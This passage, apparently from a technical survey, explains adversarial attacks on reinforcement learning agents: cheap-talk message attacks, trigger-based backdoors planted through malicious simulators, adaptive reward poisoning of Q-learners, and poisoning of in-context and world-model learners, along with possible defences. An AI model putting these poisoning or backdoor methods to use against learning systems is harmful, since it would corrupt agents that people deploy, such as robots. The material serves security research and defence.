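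This leaves the attacker with very few options. It cannot hide or falsify the true state, because the victim always receives s in full, and it cannot change the rewards or the transitions. Since f is deterministic and fixed, the attacker cannot add randomness to the observations or make the victim's environment change over time. It sees neither the victim's actions nor its parameters, so it cannot tell how much the victim has learned.

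These limits apply to the attack itself. Beforehand, the attacker chooses φ by practising on many victims of its own, and it sees a score from each.

### Why a table is immune

A tabular victim needs a row for every combination of state and message. Lu and colleagues proved that the messages cannot affect such a victim if its initial entries Q₀(s, m, a) do not depend on the message m.

To see why, compare two runs of Q-learning that use the same random numbers but different message functions, f and g. In state s, the first victim reads the row for (s, f(s)) and the second reads the row for (s, g(s)). These rows start with the same entries, so both victims take the same action, receive the same reward and reach the same next state s′. Each victim then updates its row using the reward and the best entry in its row for s′. Both values are the same for the two victims, so their rows still match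 after the update. By induction, the two victims behave identically for the whole run. A victim's rows for other messages don't affect the run, because it never visits them.

The proof depends on the restrictions. If the entry for moving right in square 3 starts at 0 under one message and at −5 under another, the attacker can send the second message in that square, and the victim will avoid moving right until exploration corrects the entry. If the attacker picked between two messages at random, it would split each state's experience across two rows, so each row would get about half as many updates. If it changed f halfway through training, it would send the victim to rows the victim had never updated.

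Lu and colleagues ruled out changing or random messages, which could harm even a tabular learner. This let them attribute any remaining effect to the victim's function approximation or its learning algorithm. A real attacker would have no reason to keep its messages fixed, but lifting the restriction would only make its attack easier.

The second result covers any victim that is guaranteed to reach an optimal policy. Each state s appears in the new problem as the single state (s, f(s)), with the same rewards and transition probabilities. The new problem is therefore the old one with its states renamed, and a policy that is optimal in one is optimal in the other. A learner that always finds an optimal policy will find one here too. The guarantee concerns the limit of unlimited training, so the messages may still slow the learner down. PPO with a neural network has no such guarantee, and neither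 result applies to it.

### How a message interferes with learning

A victim with only two states is enough to show how messages can do harm. Action A is best in state 1 and action B is best in state 2. The victim computes a score z for each state and picks A with the logistic probability σ(z), so it should learn a positive score in state 1 and a negative one in state 2. The scores are

z₁ = w₁ + v m₁ and z₂ = w₂ + v m₂

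Each state has its own weight w, but both states share the message weight v. All the weights start at zero.

Experience in state 1 pushes z₁ up. A step of size η adds η to w₁ and ηm₁ to v. The change in v also moves the score in state 2, by

η m₁ m₂

although the victim has learned nothing about state 2. If both messages equal 1, z₂ rises by η, which is the wrong direction. If m₁ is 1 and m₂ is −1, z₂ falls by η, which is the right direction. If either message is zero, the update leaves state 2 alone.

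Equal messages are harmless when the victim learns equally from both states. One update of the same size in each state changes v by η and then by −η, so the victim ends up where it would have been without messages. The damage comes from learning more from one state than from the other. After three updates in state 1 and one in state 2, w₂ is −η and v is 2η, so z₂ is +η and the victim favours the wrong action in state 2. Without messages, z₂ would be −η.

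This error eventually corrects itself. Suppose that correct choices earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, that the victim follows the exact gradient, and that it visits state 1 three times as often as state 2. The score in state 2 rises at first. As the victim becomes surer of its choice in state 1, the gradient there shrinks, and once it picks A in state 1 about 79% of the time, the score in state 2 starts to fall as it should. The attacker has only delayed this victim, but in a longer task a delay can do lasting damage if early mistakes keep the victim away from the states it still has to learn about.

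Neural networks share many weights across inputs, and their updates can interfere even without an attacker. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this within single games in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*. When an agent's score stopped improving, they copied the agent and started each of the copy's episodes where the original had got stuck. The copy had its own parameters, so learning the later part of the game could no longer disturb what the original knew about the earlier part. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the original stalled at 6,600 points, while the copy reached up to 14,500.

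Copying an agent called Rainbow in this way raised the score by a median of 25% across the Atari suite. Training the original for twice as long raised it by only 3.3%, and doubling the network's capacity by 7.4%. In *Pong*, learning about one part of the game generally reduced prediction errors in the other parts, but in *Montezuma's Revenge* it increased them. An attacker that can choose messages may therefore only have to worsen interference that the victim already suffers from.

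### Training the messages

Lu and colleagues searched for φ with evolution strategies. Each practice victim starts with new random weights, and the score is its mean reward over its entire training run. The attacker looks for messages that lower this score, while a helper, which Lu and colleagues call an ally, uses the same procedure to try to raise it. After the search, φ stays fixed and is used on new victims.

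Both slow learning and poor final behaviour lower the score. In Cartpole, where the victim must keep a pole upright on a moving cart, the maximum return is 200. A victim that earns almost nothing in the first half of training and 200 in every episode afterwards has about the same mean return as one that earns 100 throughout. A reader therefore cannot tell from a low score alone whether the victim learned late or ended up with a bad policy.

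The Cartpole search trained its 8,388,608 victims in two hours on four V100 GPUs, or about 290 victims per second on each GPU. If the attacker had to train victims one after another, at one minute each, the search would take 16 years. The paper's hyperparameter tables list 2,049 rounds of evolution instead of the 1,024 in its text, which would double the number of victims. The longest run in the paper took 20 hours.

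### What the victims learned

Besides Cartpole, the experiments used two other control tasks and a game. In Pendulum, the victim swings a rod upright and balances it, and in Reacher, it steers a jointed arm to a target. The game, MinAtar Breakout, is a miniature version of the Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks. Lu and colleagues compared the attacker and the ally with two baselines, one whose messages came from a randomly generated, untrained function and one whose messages were always zero. The random baseline tests whether an arbitrary function of the state would do as well as a trained one.

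The trained messages could raise or lower the victim's performance. In Lu and colleagues' recordings of the three control tasks, victims with an ally balanced the pole for all 200 steps, held the pendulum vertical and reached the target. Victims with an attacker also learned, but their behaviour was worse. The Cartpole victim seemed able to balance the pole, yet it often hit the edge of the track before the episode ended. The Pendulum victim spun the rod, and the Reacher victim spun its arm instead of heading for the target. In both groups the victim's actions looked highly correlated with the messages, so the victims had come to depend on an input they could have ignored.

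Lu and colleagues looked for interference in the experience that victims had collected before their training converged. They divided this experience into ten groups, from the earliest steps of an episode to the latest, and calculated the update each group would cause. With the attacker's messages, updates from early steps could conflict with updates from later ones. With the ally's messages, early and late updates were positively correlated, so learning from one part of the episode helped learning in the other. The project's online *Submission Appendix* shows the analysis for Reacher and Pendulum.

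The conflict fits the two-state example, and Cartpole also has the imbalance that the example requires. Every episode has early steps, but an unskilled victim drops the pole before reaching the late ones, so early experience dominates. However, the analysis doesn't measure how much of the lost reward is due to the conflict. An ally may also help more simply, by computing a useful feature of the state that the victim would otherwise have to learn.

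All these victims trained with PPO. The *Submission Appendix* adds preliminary Cartpole results for a second algorithm, the deep Q-network, using ten victims for each trained attacker. The error bars reflect variation among the victims. They do not measure how much the results would change if the attacker were retrained from a different starting point, which matters because the attacker's search method relies on random perturbations.

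### An attacker that learns alongside the victim

Scoring complete training runs takes a lot of compute, and an obvious shortcut is to train the attacker and the victim together. Pinto and colleagues did this in robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), where the attacker applies physical forces. Lu and colleagues tried RARL in the cheap-talk setting, but the attacker failed, even though online training let it change its messages while the victim learned.

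The two-state victim suggests a reason. A RARL attacker updates its policy while the victim's policy stays fixed, so it learns only how a message affects the victim's current behaviour. Raising m₁ by one unit changes z₁ by v. Because v is zero at the start of training, messages have no immediate effect then, and the attacker has nothing to learn from. The damage comes from η m₁ m₂, which appears only when the victim updates.

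The attacker does little better once v is positive. It can now lower z₁ by sending a negative m₁, but the victim's next update in state 1 adds ηm₁ to v, which shrinks v and makes the victim rely less on the message. Scoring the whole run avoids this problem because it rewards the attacker for how its messages affect learning.

Forces do not depend on the victim's weights in this way. In one of Pinto and colleagues' tasks, the adversary pushes the foot of a one-legged robot, and the push moves the robot whatever its network has learned. These disturbances also compound over an episode, according to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which helps to explain why very strong forces can prevent learning. But Pinto and colleagues used moderate forces, training 50 policies per task, and on four of their five tasks the robots trained against an adversary earned more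 reward on average than robots trained without one, even in tests without any disturbance.

### Planting a dependence for later use

The attacker can also use training to prepare the victim for control afterwards. In the two-state example, suppose the attacker sends the helpful pair of messages, m₁ = 1 and m₂ = −1, during training. After one update in each state, w₁ is η, w₂ is −η and v is 2η. The scores are 3η and −3η, compared with η and −η without messages, so the victim has learned faster with them. It will keep performing well as long as the messages stay the same.

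Suppose the attacker swaps the two messages after training. The score in state 1 becomes η − 2η = −η, and the score in state 2 becomes −η + 2η = η. The victim now favours the wrong action in both states, although its weights have not changed. The messages that helped it learn also created this weakness, so good performance during training does not show that a victim is safe.

Lu and colleagues automated the idea with two message functions, one with parameters φ for use during the victim's training and one with parameters ψ for use afterwards. In each practice run, a new victim trains with messages from φ. Its policy is then frozen, messages from ψ replace those from φ, and the run is scored by how well the victim's behaviour serves the attacker's goal. Evolution strategies improve φ and ψ together on that score. The second function must work on the first attempt with each trained victim,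 without access to the victim's parameters or earlier trials on it.

The attacker's goals differed from the tasks the victims had learned. In Cartpole, the attacker aimed to keep the cart at a chosen position. In Pendulum, it aimed to hold the rod near a chosen angle instead of upright, and in Reacher it aimed to move the arm to a different target. In the published recordings, the victims generally performed their own tasks well under the training messages and switched to the attacker's goal as soon as the messages changed, without further training.

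Lu and colleagues also compared the results with an oracle, an agent trained with direct rewards for achieving the attacker's goal. The comparison is demanding because the attacker has to work through a network trained for something else.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the training messages had prepared the victims consistently. They trained ten Cartpole victims with the learned φ and ten with a randomly generated one, then varied the message in several states and recorded the average probability of moving left. For victims trained with the learned φ, this probability changed with the message in a similar way from state to state. The attacker could therefore predict how a message would affect a victim it had never examined.

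The proof about tabular victims does not cover this variant, since it assumes a single message function. If the messages change after training, a tabular victim looks up rows that still hold their initial entries and behaves as if it had never been trained. An attacker could use this to make the victim fail. But the attacker has not influenced those entries, so it can only choose, in each state, between the trained behaviour and the untrained one.

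### Where such channels might exist

The attack requires an input that the victim reads, the task does not need, and an outsider can write to. Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021), in *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, offer evidence for the first two conditions. They repeatedly trained agents and removed the 20% of weights with the smallest magnitudes. In a navigation game, this pruning disconnected entire inputs from the network, such as pixels for places that a patrolling enemy could never reach. A new agent that received only the remaining inputs learned just as quickly. In MinAtar Breakout, one of the games that Lu and colleagues attacked, pruning removed the bottom row of the inputs that track the ball, because the game is over when the ball gets there.

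Unneeded inputs are therefore common even in standard test environments, but outsiders can't change any of these pixels. Foerster's example in the TalkRL interview comes closer to meeting the third condition. A trading agent may read the whole order book, which lists outstanding offers to buy and sell. Offers far from the current price are cheap to place and may seem irrelevant, so a rival could use them as messages. Foerster suggested that, in the extreme case, the rival could train other participants to make money for it.

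The order book would be harder to use than the channel in the experiments. The rival would have to observe the same state as the victim and place the right offers at every step of training. Other traders' distant offers would add noise to the messages. An offer would also stop being cheap talk if someone unexpectedly accepted it, because the trade would cost the rival money and change the market.

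The messages could go unnoticed because they never contradict the true state, and an engineer who considers an input irrelevant may never check it. An engineer who did check would find a strong clue, since the victims' actions closely followed the messages. A harmful attacker also produces a poor training curve, although training can go badly for many other reasons. The test-time variant is harder to spot because the victim can perform well until the attacker switches the messages.

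### What the attacker must know

Like any attack trained on practice victims, this one needs a faithful simulator of the real victim's training. The messages also worked on victims with new random weights, but the experiments do not establish that an attack evolved against one learning algorithm would work against an unknown one, or that the method would succeed in a large, complex environment. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication or direct extension, so the evidence still comes from the original four small environments.

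More recent attacks don't need practice victims because they give the attacker other powers. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who releases a malicious simulator. The simulator receives the victim's actions and returns states, but the victim's owner computes the rewards separately, so the developer can neither see nor change them. The paper's attack, Daze, is meant to make the victim take a chosen action whenever it observes a particular signal, called the trigger.

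During training, the simulator occasionally shows the trigger. If the victim responds with the chosen action, the simulator returns the ordinary state without advancing the simulation, and the victim loses nothing. If it responds differently, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for a while. Random actions do badly in almost any task worth learning, so the victim earns more by responding to the trigger with the chosen action, and the developer doesn't need to know the task.

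In three simulated robot tasks, the trigger appeared on 1% of steps, and the trained victims took the attacker's chosen action in 92% to 99% of triggered states. Two earlier attacks, which could read and alter the rewards, reached at most 66% in those tasks. Performance without the trigger stayed close to normal. In the running-robot task, for example, the average return was 1,628 with the attack and 1,736 without it. Rathbun and colleagues then transferred poisoned policies to physical robots. One normally crossed an intersection safely but accelerated into a collision when the trigger was present.

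In the simulated robot tasks, the trigger was a flag appended to the victim's observation, much like a cheap-talk message. Unlike in cheap talk, the simulator changes what happens after the flag appears, so the flag carries information that the victim needs. Rathbun and colleagues proved that, if random behaviour is never optimal, every optimal policy in the altered environment obeys the trigger and also solves the original task. A victim guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy will therefore acquire the backdoor from Daze, even though fixed messages could not permanently harm it.

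Falsified observations can mislead a tabular learner as well. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes an attack that randomly perturbs the victim's state observations during training, so the victim experiences false transition rules and learns the best policy for those rules. On the chain, the attacker might report square 2 when the victim is in square 3. The victim would then update the wrong row of its table, which appended messages can never make it do.

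### Defences

In the TalkRL interview, Foerster treated defence in real settings as an open question. The simplest defence against cheap talk is to remove inputs that the task does not need, but these can be difficult to identify. In environments without an attacker, the pruning method of Vischer and colleagues finds them by looking for small weights. In the two-state backdoor, however, the message weight is 2η while the other two weights have size η, so pruning would remove the true state information first. A designer would do better to use knowledge of the task, or to train a second victim without the suspect input and check whether it performs as well.

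If removing the input is too risky, the designer can scramble it during training. When each message is independently set to 1 or −1 with equal probability, the product m₁m₂ averages zero, and so does the interference between the two states. Individual updates still move the message weight up and down, which adds noise to learning. Scrambling would also destroy any useful information in the input.

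A defender could test a finished policy before deployment by holding the true state fixed, varying the suspect input and checking whether the actions change. Lu and colleagues used this kind of measurement to show that their attacker had shaped its victims consistently. The defender needs some idea of which inputs to vary and over what range, because a policy may respond only to unusual values or to particular combinations.

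Reducing interference within the network would address the weakness more directly. In the Atari experiments of Fedus and colleagues, using separate parameters for different parts of a task reduced interference, but it would also prevent useful generalisation between those parts. Enlarging the network is less promising, because doubling its size helped little in those experiments.

None of these measures would reliably stop Daze. Comparison with clean training data is impossible when the simulator itself is malicious, and Rathbun and colleagues found no existing defence that applies directly. For now, they recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code the victim's owner can inspect. They warn, however, that inspection may miss an attack disguised as the random variation that developers often deliberately add to simulators.

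## How does an attacker steer a learner by changing its rewards?

An attacker that can change rewards controls the quantity the victim tries to maximise, so it can mislead even the tabular learners that fixed messages cannot affect. Anyone who supplies rewards has some of this power, including the users of a chatbot that learns from the tone of their replies. Physical access to a device can also be enough. In *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026) corrupted a microcontroller's reward calculation by briefly disturbing its electrical signals.

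The most detailed analysis is still the 2020 work of Zhang and colleagues, the source of the five-square chain. Their attacker reads a Q-learner's table and adds a number δ, at most Δ in absolute value, to each reward.

### The attacker's own decision process

For this attacker, the learning victim is part of the environment. After each of the victim's moves, the attacker observes

ξ = (s, a, s′, r, Q)

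which contains the victim's state, its action, the next state, the true reward and the current table. The attacker's action is δ. The victim then makes its usual Q-learning update with r + δ in place of r, and chooses its next move from the new table. That move, the environment's response and the new table make up the attacker's next state. Because the learning rate α multiplies the reward, a change of δ moves the updated entry by αδ, so the attacker has more influence over a victim that learns quickly. With α = 0.9, as in the experiments, a single fine of 1 lowers an entry by 0.9.

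The attacker wants the victim to reach the target policy in as little time as possible. On the chain, the target policy is to move left in square 1 and right in the other three squares. Only the move in square 1 differs from what the victim would learn without the attack.

Counting the steps off target gives the attacker little guidance while it trains, because a table that is nearly on target counts the same as one that is far off. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the count with a smoother loss:

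ρ = Σ max(0, best non-target value − best target value + η)

The sum runs over the states where the attacker has a preference, and η is a small margin that rules out ties. If the victim has learned the true values, moving right in square 1 is worth 0.385 and moving left is worth 0.247, so that square adds about 0.14 + η to the loss. Any δ that narrows the gap now lowers the loss, even if the victim still prefers to move right.

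The smooth loss can also favour the slower of two attacks. An attack with a loss of 0.4 at each of two steps totals 0.8, while one with a loss of 0.05 at each of ten steps totals only 0.5, although its victim spends five times as long off target.

Zhang and colleagues trained the attacker with TD3, which Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) introduced in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*. TD3 suits actions that can take any value in a range, as δ can. An actor network maps the attack state to δ. Two critic networks estimate the total future reward, which here is the negative of the total future loss. Training adjusts the actor so that its output gets a higher estimate from one of the critics.

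TD3 has two critics because a learner that picks the highest of several noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is wrong by +1 or −1 at random. The higher estimate then averages 0.5. TD3 counters this by training both critics towards a target that uses the lower of their two estimates:

y = reward + discount × min(Q₁, Q₂)

It also updates the actor less often than the critics and adds noise to the actions used to compute the critics' targets, so that the actor doesn't learn to exploit errors in the critics' estimates. Zhang and colleagues trained each attacker for 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, tested it every ten episodes and kept the best version.

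### Why fixed changes work slowly

*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) studies non-adaptive attacks, in which δ depends only on the victim's move. The victim then faces a fixed set of rewards, so the usual convergence guarantee for Q-learning still applies. Despite its name, the "adaptive target attack" in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is also non-adaptive in this sense, because it penalises non-target actions regardless of what the learner has learned.

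Zhang and colleagues built a non-adaptive attack by working backwards from the table of action values they wanted the victim to learn. They raised the true optimal values of target actions by Δ/(1 + γ) and lowered those of other actions by the same amount, then calculated the rewards that would produce this table. For Δ = 0.2 on the chain, the attacker adds about 0.135 to the reward for moving left into the wall in square 1 and subtracts 0.2 from the reward for moving right from there. The value of moving left becomes 0.352 and that of moving right becomes 0.280, so the victim will eventually prefer to move left.

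However, the victim can only learn about the wall by visiting square 1. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, each episode starts next to the goal, and the target policy sends the victim right from there, so it moves left only when it explores. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, half of the victim's random choices match the move it already prefers, so it goes the other way on only 5% of steps.

At that rate, the victim needs 20 steps on average to get from square 4 to square 3. Getting from square 3 to square 2 takes another 400, because the victim usually turns back and has to start again, and getting from square 2 to square 1 takes 7,620. A victim that already follows the target policy elsewhere therefore needs about 8,040 steps to reach square 1 for the first time. Adding one more square to the chain would raise the total to about 153,000.

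In the experiment, the victim spent an average of about 9,430 of 100,000 steps off target under this attack with Δ = 0.2. The calculation suggests that the attacker spent most of those steps waiting for the victim to wander far enough left.

The general theorem gives only an upper bound on the time to target, so it does not prove that every non-adaptive attack is slow. The bound is a constant times the fifth power of the covering time, which is the time the victim needs to try every action in every state. Covering time can grow exponentially with the number of states. The evidence for slowness comes from the chain and from experiments in which Zhang and colleagues used TD3 to search for better non-adaptive attacks.

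### Leading the victim to each lesson

The Fast Adaptive Attack avoids the wait by using rewards to guide the victim to the states where it has something to learn. Its basic step greedily changes one entry. The attacker calculates what the entry would become without interference, then picks the smallest δ that puts the desired action ahead.

If a victim already knows the true values in square 1 and η is 0.01, the attacker needs only one visit to raise the entry for left above the entry for right. If the victim moves left, the entry for left would stay at 0.247 without a bonus, and the attacker needs it to reach 0.395. Dividing the difference by α = 0.9 gives a bonus of about 0.165. If the victim moves right, a fine of 0.165 pushes the entry for right just below the entry for left.

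The attacker must keep changing the rewards to maintain this result. After the fine, for example, each further step into the wall takes 0.1 from the victim's reward and would lower the entry for left again, so the attacker has to add about 0.125 to the reward every time.

If the attacker applied the greedy change to the target policy everywhere, a victim that never explored would never reach square 1, because the target policy leads away from it. The Fast Adaptive Attack therefore uses a series of temporary policies, one for each target state.

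On the chain, the attacker starts with square 1, the target state farthest from the start. It rewards moves to the left and penalizes moves to the right until the victim reaches square 1, then teaches the victim to prefer moving into the wall there. Next it teaches the victim to move right in square 2. The temporary policy still leads the victim left from squares 3 and 4, but it doesn't change what the victim learned in square 1. The attacker then handles squares 3 and 4 in the same way.

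The order matters because the attacker never undoes what it has taught. If it first taught the victim to move right in square 2, it could no longer lead the victim through that square to square 1. On the chain, starting with the farthest state avoids this problem. The victim can still be delayed, because once it has learned to walk into the wall, it stays there until a random move or the end of the episode moves it.

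### When the adaptive attack is fast

Zhang and colleagues proved that the Fast Adaptive Attack's expected time to target is at most

k|S||A|H/(1 − ε) + (|A|/(1 − ε)) (|A|/ε)ᵏ D

Here k is the number of target states, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and H is the maximum episode length. D is the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect, for a victim that takes the best route but still explores.

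The first term covers the time spent teaching the victim, and the second covers the time spent moving it between states. The second term contains a factor of |A|/ε for each target state because an action the victim has already been taught may lead it the wrong way, and the attacker must then wait for exploration to produce the move it needs. With two actions and ε = 0.1, each target state multiplies the second term by 20.

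The bound is polynomial in the number of states, |S|, only if Δ is large enough that the attacker never has to truncate a change, k grows no faster than the logarithm of |S|, and episode length and travel time grow polynomially. For instance, if k is at most the natural logarithm of |S|, then 20ᵏ is at most about |S|³. Travel time does grow polynomially in grid worlds.

The five-square chain is not the kind of case these conditions are meant to describe, because all four squares before the goal are target states. The factor 20⁴ alone is 160,000, yet the attack took about 30 steps. The proof allows for any order of lessons, so it does not account for the benefit of starting with the farthest state.

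An attacker whose rewards have no size limit can also fail because the learner takes too long to reach some states. *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* (Zhang, Bharti and colleagues, 2020) studies the same problem from a teacher's point of view. A teacher that can place the learner in any state needs at most |S|(|A| − 1) steps on average, but one that controls only the rewards can need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the distance to the most remote state.

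Their hardest example contains a corridor in which any wrong move ends the attempt. Changing the rewards can make the learner prefer the right move at every square, but it can't stop the learner from exploring. If exploration causes a wrong move with probability 0.1 at each of 100 squares, the learner gets through about once in 37,600 episodes.

### What the experiments found

With Δ = 1, the Fast Adaptive Attack left the victim off target for an average of 30.4 out of 100,000 steps on the five-square chain. When Zhang and colleagues let TD3 add its own correction to each δ, the average fell to 13. The hand-built method can be improved with shortcuts. For example, the attacker could penalise a move to the left just as the victim makes it. The victim would still get closer to square 1, but it would already prefer moving right from the square it had just left.

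The comparison with 9,430 steps is uneven because the non-adaptive attack had a bound of only 0.2. Zhang and colleagues also compared the attacks at equal bounds of Δ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The best non-adaptive attacks found with TD3 improved only slightly as Δ grew, so the adaptive attack still has a real advantage at Δ = 1. That advantage shrank quickly as Δ decreased, and at Δ = 0.1 adaptive attacks did no better than non-adaptive ones.

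The chain's rewards may explain why. With Δ = 0.1, the attacker can at most cancel the cost of a step to the left, while reaching the goal still earns at least 0.8, so the attacker has little to offer the victim for staying away from the goal. All the attacks still worked at this bound, although it is below the thresholds that guarantee success for the two hand-built methods.

Another experiment varied the length of the chain from 3 to 12 states and set Δ = 2 for every attack. The time to target grew roughly exponentially for the best non-adaptive attack and linearly for both versions of the Fast Adaptive Attack. These results support the claimed difference in speed more directly than the theorems do, at least for chains.

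TD3 did much worse without the hand-built attack as a starting point. Zhang and colleagues tested it this way on chains of 6 and 12 states and on two target policies in a 10 × 10 grid. In each of the four cases, it missed at least one target action. They suspect poor exploration, because TD3 tries new attacks by adding random noise to δ, which rarely leads the victim to a few remote states. The attacker learns to control the states that the victim visits often, but not how to reach the others.

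The discount factor may have made this worse. At 0.99 per step, a benefit 460 steps away counts less than 1% as much as an immediate one, so the attacker has little incentive to start a long detour. Starting from the Fast Adaptive Attack helps with both problems because the victim already reaches every target state during practice.

In the grid, the target actions formed a path from one target state to the next, and how much TD3 improved the hand-built attack depended on where the farthest state lay on that path. For one target policy, it was at the start, so a victim sent there would follow the path through the other states where it still had to learn the target action, and TD3 had little to improve. For the other policy, the farthest state was in the middle, and refinement with TD3 cut the attack from about 1,000 steps to about 500.

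Zhang and colleagues also attacked a deep Q-network that could already balance a pole on a cart. The attacker tried to make the network perform as badly as possible while it continued training. Because a neural network has no small table for the attacker to read, the researchers froze every layer except the last. The attack learned with TD3 degraded the victim much faster than subtracting 1.1 from every reward. That subtraction was already harmful because it turned the usual reward of 1 per step into −0.1, which made dropping the pole early the better choice.

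### Attacking when the victim is uncertain

An attacker can adapt to a large network without reading all its weights if a simpler signal shows when the victim is easy to influence. *When Critics Disagree* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) uses the difference between the victim's two critics as this signal. The victim is a soft actor-critic agent, which has an actor and two critics like TD3 but also rewards the actor for keeping its choices random.

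The victim controls a simulated radio transmitter that shares a frequency band with licensed users. It sets the transmission power and adjusts a panel that reflects the signal towards the receiver, and its reward is the data rate. The attacker sees this reward and the outputs of the victim's two critics for the current state and action. It needs no other knowledge of the environment, but it needs access to values that a victim would normally keep internal.

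At each step the attacker measures the gap |Q₁ − Q₂| and compares it with the last 200 gaps. If the gap is in the top quarter, the attacker subtracts δ from the reward with probability p. In the main comparison, δ is 1.5 and p is 0.5. If the gaps stay in a steady range, the attacker changes about one reward in eight.

Tashman and Cherkaoui compared the disagreement attack with one that changed every other reward, and with an earlier method that attacks when the victim is exploring heavily. In runs with ten random seeds, the disagreement attack reduced the data rate more than either alternative. They report the results as learning curves and give no percentage for the loss. Larger values of δ and p did more damage. The attack also removed much of the benefit of enlarging the reflecting panel from 6 elements to 16.

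The disagreement attack outperforms the fixed schedule even though the schedule changes about four times as many rewards. This is probably because the schedule does not depend on the victim's actions. It lowers the average reward of every action by the same amount, which adds noise but leaves their ranking unchanged. The disagreement attack penalises actions whose value the critics still disagree about, so it can deter the victim from actions it still needs to try.

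The experiment does not completely isolate the value of the signal. A stricter test would change the same number of rewards at random times. The attacker also follows a hand-written rule and only tries to reduce performance. Unlike the attacks of Zhang and colleagues, it has no target policy.

In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) attacked another soft actor-critic agent whenever its performance exceeded a threshold. The attacker either reversed the sign of the reward or multiplied it by a factor below 1. When the threshold was high, shrinking the reward did more harm than reversing it. The defence clipped extreme rewards and discarded any too far from the recent average. It helped against sign reversal, but it relies on ten clean rewards at the start, and an attacker that made smaller changes might stay within the accepted range.

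### Learning from the history instead of the table

Adaptive attackers can also work from past interactions alone. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, trained one against a transformer that learns in context. The transformer's weights stay fixed during the attack, but its behaviour changes as its record of actions and rewards grows, so false rewards in that record can mislead it much as they mislead a Q-learner.

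In the main test, the learner chose 500 times among five options with unknown average rewards. The attacker could alter 40% of the rewards, with a penalty for exceeding its budget. The non-adaptive attacker learned one fixed shift for each option. The adaptive attacker was itself a transformer that read the history of choices and true rewards. Sasnauskas and colleagues trained it with a basic policy-gradient method.

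A victim that chose at random would have a regret of about 167. A victim trained to withstand non-adaptive attacks had a regret of 22.8 against those attacks, but 88.1 against an adaptive attacker. Training against adaptive attackers reduced the regret against them to 37.1, but increased the regret when nobody interfered from 13.8 to 21.3.

Adaptation made much less difference against Thompson sampling, a standard method with no protection against false rewards. Its regret was 94.3 under the non-adaptive attack designed for it and 104.2 (with an uncertainty of about 27) under the adaptive one. A fixed distortion was already enough to mislead Thompson sampling, while using the history helped the attacker more against a victim that had learned not to be misled by fixed distortions.

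## How much must an attacker know about the victim and its environment?

An attacker may have access to information during the real victim's training and to resources for preparing beforehand, such as a copy of the environment, practice victims, or policies that somebody already trained there. The label "black-box" usually describes only the access during the attack. The attacker that misled the in-context learners, for example, read only their choices and rewards, but it had first practised on many similar learners. The messages in *Adversarial Cheap Talk* need no feedback from the real victim, but the search for them used millions of simulated victims.

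An attacker may lack knowledge of the victim's algorithm and parameters, the environment's rewards and transitions, or both. It must then estimate the missing information or use a method that doesn't need it.

### An early attack through a replica

Behzadan and Munir's 2017 attack on a Pong player already combined both kinds of access. *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018), a survey of security in deep reinforcement learning, divides the attack into a preparation phase and an exploitation phase. During preparation, the attacker trains the network that supplies the target policy. In the experiment, the attacker trained this network on the victim's reward with the sign reversed, which required the reward function and a copy of the game. During exploitation, the attacker relies on a replica of the victim that starts with random weights and learns from the same altered frames as the victim.

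The attacker has to use a replica of the victim's network to estimate how the victim will respond to changed pixels. If the replica is inaccurate, a change that fools it may have no effect on the victim. Behzadan and Munir tested whether such changes transfer by training a second network of similar architecture on the same stored experience, and found that frames that fooled the first network also affected the second. A real victim could differ from its replica more than these two networks differed from each other.

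Better knowledge of the network would not make the method work on every learner. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, adapted it to policy-gradient learners and gave it the victim's true parameters, but it still failed to produce the target action in most cases. A deep Q-network usually takes the action with the highest value, so a tiny change can switch its choice. A policy-gradient learner chooses at random according to its probabilities, so if altered pixels raise the probability of the target action to 0.51, the learner still does something else 49% of the time.

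### The benchmark of full knowledge

An attacker with full access to the victim and the environment has only chance events left to predict. The 2020 reward attacks of Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues need the true environment but not the victim's algorithm. For discounted rewards, their fine for taking a non-target action a in state s is

Δ*(s, a) = max(0, Q(s, a) − V(s) + ε/μ(s))

Here Q and V are values under the target policy. As in the average-reward version, ε is the required margin and μ(s) is the neighbouring policy's share of time in s, but that share is now discounted. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses this fine as a benchmark for attackers that know less. An attacker that leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged cannot guarantee the margin with a smaller fine for any action in any state.

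Errors matter most in rarely visited states. With ε = 0.1 and μ(s) = 0.1, the last term is 1. An attacker that overestimates μ(s) as 0.2 sets this term to 0.5, and the target policy may no longer outperform other policies by the full margin. An attacker that underestimates μ(s) as 0.05 sets the term to 2 and makes a larger change than necessary.

### Known weights, sampled dynamics

The world-model attack of Hu and colleagues (2026) requires slightly less than full knowledge. The attacker knows the victim's initial weights and training loss, and can collect experience in a clean copy of the environment while preparing. It then alters the stored data once, before the developer fine-tunes the model, so it doesn't need to watch the victim learn.

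The attacker must predict what fine-tuning will do. It chooses the poisoned data based on their gradient at the initial weights, so its prediction may become less accurate as training changes the weights. The poisoned data reproduced even less of the harmful model's damage in humanoid walking than in dog running. Installing the harmful model directly lowered the return there from 868 to 307, but the poisoned data lowered it only to 775.

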